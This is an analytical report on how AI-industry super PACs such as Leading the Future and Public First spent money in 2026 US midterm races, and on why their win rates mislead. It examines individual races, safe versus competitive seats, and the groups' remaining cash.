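Foushee led by little more than 1,000 votes after election night, with a recount to come, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Transformer later recorded her as the winner. Public First's spending could easily have decided a race that close, and it was an eighth of what the group spent on Bores. But the group, which campaigns for AI regulation, had helped defeat a candidate who wanted to ban new data centres.

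#### Illinois: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean

In March, Leading the Future supported two former members of Congress who were running in Democratic primaries to return to the House. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. Jackson had gone to prison for misusing campaign funds, so his defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI money.

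Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, and its account suggests that their ads and fliers only occasionally mentioned either technology. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the biggest loss was in the Senate race, where crypto groups spent $10.3 million but failed to stop Juliana Stratton.

#### South Carolina: Darline Graham

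Leading the Future made its largest general election commitment in South Carolina, for a Senate seat that had looked safe for Republicans. Senator Lindsey Graham died suddenly in July, and the governor appointed Graham's sister, Darline Graham, to replace him. She won the Republican nomination in an August runoff with Trump's support. *Top Republican super PAC pledges $5 million for South Carolina Senate race* (Bowman and Shabad, 2026) reports that Trump carried the state by 18 points in 2024 and that its last Democratic senator left office in 2005.

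By October the race was close. The Democratic candidate, paediatrician Annie Andrews, had spent $6.1 million on ads since the start of September, while outside Republican groups had spent $687,000. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races then planned to add $5 million. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham by Stan's count. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts spending by AI groups at nearly $4.1 million, including the runoff. By either count, the network's spending to help Graham was similar to what her party's main Senate super PAC planned to add.

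Andrews brought AI into the campaign herself by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline", and she won. The nickname suggests Andrews thought a link to the AI industry would hurt a candidate even in a conservative state. It's hard to tell whether that link hurt her opponent, because Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night.

In the Kansas race, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group separate from both networks, ran one of the few ads that discussed AI. The ad promoted the technology and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, so the result is weak evidence of whether the message works.

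#### Colorado: Gabe Evans

Public First had more success in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican who lost his seat to Democrat Manny Rutinel. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had already spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. White counts this as a win for the part of the industry that wants regulation, and notes that the other AI groups probably don't see it as a shared victory.

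### Was there another race like NY-12?

The closest parallel was in North Carolina's 1st district. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, the union-backed group that had also supported Bores, spent $612,000 against her. She lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

AI groups spent on both sides, but in different rounds. Guardrails Alliance isn't part of the Public First network. The two sums total $1.1 million, about 4% of what AI-linked groups spent in NY-12.

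In one case, both networks supported the same candidate, Representative Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. Leading the Future spent $473,000 to help him in the primaries, and Public First spent $808,000.

In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat with Public First's support and reached the general election. Leading the Future spent nothing against him in the primary, though his race had seemed the most likely place for a second fight between the two networks. Like Bores, Wiener was a state legislator running for a safe Democratic seat, and he wrote SB 53, California's counterpart to the RAISE Act.

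This counts against the theory that the network wanted to punish any legislator who wrote an AI safety law, since Wiener would have been an obvious target. But attacking one legislator may be enough to deter others. The network may also have thought Wiener was too well known to beat, or noticed by the spring that its attacks were making Bores famous.

### Why win rates mislead

According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by early July, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only NY-12.

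These records count every race equally, no matter how much the group spent on it. Public First won ten of 11 races, or 91%. But it had spent $20 million by then, roughly two-thirds of it (about $13 million) on Bores, who lost.

Leading the Future did much better on that measure. The $1.4 million it spent on Jackson was only about 6% of the $24 million it had spent by the end of June. However, a candidate can win without the network's spending having made any difference. Nine of the 14 Democrats it supported in primaries were sitting House members, who rarely lose primaries.

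#### Safe and competitive races

Molly White, who publishes Citation Needed and its spending tracker, addresses this problem by grouping races by how uncertain they were. Her tracker treats a general election as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. If they rated it likely or solid for one party, the tracker counts money that helped the favourite as backing a likely or certain winner (White, in *Election results*).

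The method makes the biggest difference for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose tactics Leading the Future copied. A newsletter reported after the election that Fairshake backed winners in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of 92%. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting candidates who lost.

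She also reported that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races called by the morning after the vote. It would be misleading to apply that figure to the AI networks, because crypto groups supplied most of the money, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race. Only five of the 12 races involved either AI network:

| Race | Network's choice | Amount | November result |
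|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
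| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two out of three. These are too few races to say that one network chose better than the other. Public First's record also depends on when it is counted, because Marques won the nomination but lost in November.

Races for seats considered safe can also be close. In the spring, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to help three Republican candidates in primaries for seats that Fox News described as reliably Republican. One candidate was Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, which White listed as too close to call on the morning after the general election.

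#### The effect of a Democratic year

Republicans lost four of the five races in the table, where their opponents were Democrats or, in Nebraska, an independent. Party affiliation probably explains these results better than anything the AI groups did. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, read the national result as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined.

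Other Republican spenders did just as badly. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses FEC filings up to 13 November, only 3% of the $345.1 million spent by the main Republican Senate super PAC backed winners. Across all outside groups, 44% of general election money in called races was on the winning side. A low success rate in November therefore doesn't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

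#### How the networks described their records

Stan quotes Public First calling the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claim is self-serving and omits Public First's own losses. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side of the industry had lost.

Leading the Future described its aim differently. In July its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group's money would keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, supporting someone who was going to win anyway isn't a waste, because a new member of Congress may remember who helped. Sledge similarly suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal might be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who could block regulation.

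That may be a sensible way to spend money, but whether it worked depends on how those members vote, not on the win rate.

### What changed after June

Both networks had planned to spend heavily in the autumn. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that Public First Action would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. Leading the Future had just moved $10 million to each of its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios.

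Most of that spending had not happened by late October. Public First's reported primary spending covered fewer than 20 races, and the network had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before 26 October. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of that analysis, reports that Leading the Future had money in competitive races only because of Graham. The super PAC spent the rest on safe seats.

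By August the network was endorsing candidates in state elections as well as congressional ones, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). State legislatures had passed the laws its donors disliked, so they were a natural place to look for allies.

Leading the Future did not change how it paid its bills. By late October, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, the two Delaware firms in Campaign Legal Center's complaint. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

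#### Why they held back

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, according to Stan. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

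Similarly, in a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had received help from an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and many people will say they dislike outside money when a pollster asks them directly. Voters who see an ad about immigration often won't know that an AI group paid for it.

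Even without a public backlash, the networks would probably have spent less in the autumn than in the primaries. In safe seats, money matters mostly in the primary. Groups that want allies in both parties also have little to gain from helping one party beat the other, especially if they might be opposing the next majority. But these reasons were just as clear in July, when Carson was still planning to enter dozens more races.

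Public First may have had less money available. Its three super PACs held a combined $2.1 million at the end of June, after Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent heavily on Bores. The nonprofit behind them had raised far more, but it couldn't spend all of that on campaigns.

#### What Leading the Future had left

Leading the Future could have spent much more. The table shows its cash at different points in the cycle, though some figures cover only the parent super PAC.

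| Date | Cash | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $49.6 million | Parent and affiliated super PACs |
| End of March | About $51 million | Parent super PAC |
| End of June | $31.5 million | Parent, after sending $20 million to affiliates |
| Latest report before the election | $34 million | Whole network |
| After the election | Just over $20 million | Whole network |

The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government. The group claimed $70 million for the same date, according to NOTUS, but that included its nonprofits. By April it said the network had raised more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

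Between March and June the parent's cash fell by almost exactly the amount it sent to its affiliates, so it probably raised little more that quarter than it needed for its other costs, after raising $25 million the quarter before. That gives some support to the claim by Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, in October that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its "biggest backers are walking away". But he was speaking for a rival, and slower fundraising doesn't prove that any donor had left. The network still finished the midterms with enough money for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.
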